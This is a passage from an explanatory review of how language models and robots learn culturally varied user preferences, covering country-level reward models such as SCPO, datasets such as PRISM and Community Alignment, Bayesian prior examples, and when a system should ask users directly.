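Using the local language barely helped or made things worse. Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the four models, although Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of those questions. The largest gains removed only about a fifth of the distance. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because one answer can't match a divided country. If people split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, the best single answer is still 0.4 away. The gains were mostly in religion, gender roles and work,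 while trust in institutions and views on democracy stayed hard to predict.

For a prior, the spread of opinion within a country matters as much as the average opinion. If 40% of people in a country have some preference, a system that starts at 40% needs to see three of a user's choices to become 90% sure that the user has it, compared with two if it starts at 50%. A system that has learned a stereotype and starts at 5% needs five, whether or not it knows the user's country. Zhang and colleagues found a wide spread of preferences in all five of their countries, so a good forecast has to be a distribution. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on the separate, normative question of whether an assistant should adjust its answers to a user's country at all.

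### Mixing the priors of several groups

A system that doesn't know the user's group can average the priors of many groups and update each group's weight as it learns about the user. Suppose there are ten equally likely groups, and a preference has a probability of 50% in one group and 5% in the other nine. Its overall probability is then 9.5%, and the system still needs five choices to be 90% sure of it.

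Suppose the user's first three choices concern other things, and each is three times as probable in that group as in the rest. The group's weight rises from 10% to 27/(27+9), or 75%. The probability of the preference rises to 39% before the user has made any choice about it, and three such choices are then enough. Bose and colleagues' questioning system benefits from the same effect when it learns from other users' profiles which preferences go together.

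Oh and colleagues describe two reward-modelling methods of this kind. PAL represents each user as a weighted combination of typical preference patterns, and VPL represents a user's preferences with a hidden variable. Both can serve users who have no group label. But Oh and colleagues say that tests of these methods mostly use synthetic choices or choices between images, and report averages over users rather than results for each population. The tests therefore don't show whether people from under-represented countries gain as much as everyone else.

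### Preference data from more countries

Oh and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, on the choices that PRISM participants there had made. Their starting model, trained on general data, predicted 58.6% of choices correctly. Ordinary further training on a country's own data raised this to 62.1%, and their method, SCPO, raised it to 63.4%. With a larger and newer starting model, further training barely improved accuracy, from 62.6% to 62.9% with the ordinary method and at best 63.0% with SCPO.

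SCPO drops many of the pairs on which a country's people agree with the starting model, and gives the others a weight that falls as the disagreement grows. With the standard setting, the weight is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is how much higher the starting model scores the answer that people rejected. A pair with $d = 0.5$ gets a weight of 0.61, and one with $d = 2$ gets 0.14. Strong disagreement can come from careless rating, but it can also reflect the preferences that most distinguish a country. In that case, the starting model's prior limits how much the new model learns of those preferences.

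Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the pairs where a country's people contradicted the starting model, which that model gets wrong by definition. Ordinary further training got 27% of them right, and SCPO got 29%. Some of the people's choices are mistakes, so 100% is not a sensible target. Training only on the contradicting pairs, without the weights, raised accuracy on them to 63% but lowered accuracy on all of a country's choices to 47%.

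PRISM is small, but a more basic limit is that training on its prompts and answers does little to teach a model a given value, such as traditional or self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues tried four training methods, and the trained models were barely more likely to express the value than before. To rule out noisy raters, they had GPT-4o choose the answer in each pair that better fitted the value. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and answers from language models tend to lean the same way. When a model wrote four answers to a request, 60% to 80% of the time none leaned traditional, or none leaned towards survival values.

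As with the tie between rewards B and C, religious and secular raters are about equally likely to make the same choice between two secular answers, so these choices barely change the odds between the two kinds of rater, however many raters there are. Offering more varied answers is the equivalent of moving the laptop. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. For the methods that retrain a model, the trained model had expressed the value better than the original in about half of comparisons, and this rose to between 70% and 90%. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such data, but not how well it would learn from real people's choices.

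Zhang and colleagues then used this method to collect real choices for a dataset called Community Alignment:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Conversations per person (median) | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts that at least ten people judged | None | 2,582 |

The dataset in the last row can be used to measure how much people disagree about the same answers, which isn't possible with only one judge per prompt. But its participants come from only five countries. *PLURAL* (2026) covers 20 countries by turning survey responses into about 500,000 artificial comparisons. Training on them reduced the error in matching a country's survey profile by up to 27.7%, and 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. Surveys reach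 people who never rate chatbots, but a language model has to turn their responses into realistic scenarios and can add its own assumptions.

### Asking the person

A direct answer can distinguish between preferences when behaviour can't. If someone says "keep the cup away from the laptop", that settles the choice between B and C in any room, whatever the prior. Carefully chosen questions also helped OPEN, the method from Handa and colleagues, but their study was too small to show whether such questions work as well for people with unusual preferences.

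A skewed prior can also determine which people a robot asks about their preferences. A robot that asks only when it is uncertain, like the one Peng, Bobu and colleagues built, is least likely to ask the people whose preferences its prior predicts worst.

The robot could instead weigh how much it would lose by making a mistake. Suppose it loses 100 points for acting on the wrong preference and 1 point for asking a question. If it thinks one preference is 95% likely and the other 5%, guessing the likelier one has an expected loss of 5 points, so it should ask. It would stop asking only when it gave the other preference a probability below 1%. This rule protects people with rare preferences as long as the prior isn't overconfident, but Renda and colleagues found that language models' priors often are.
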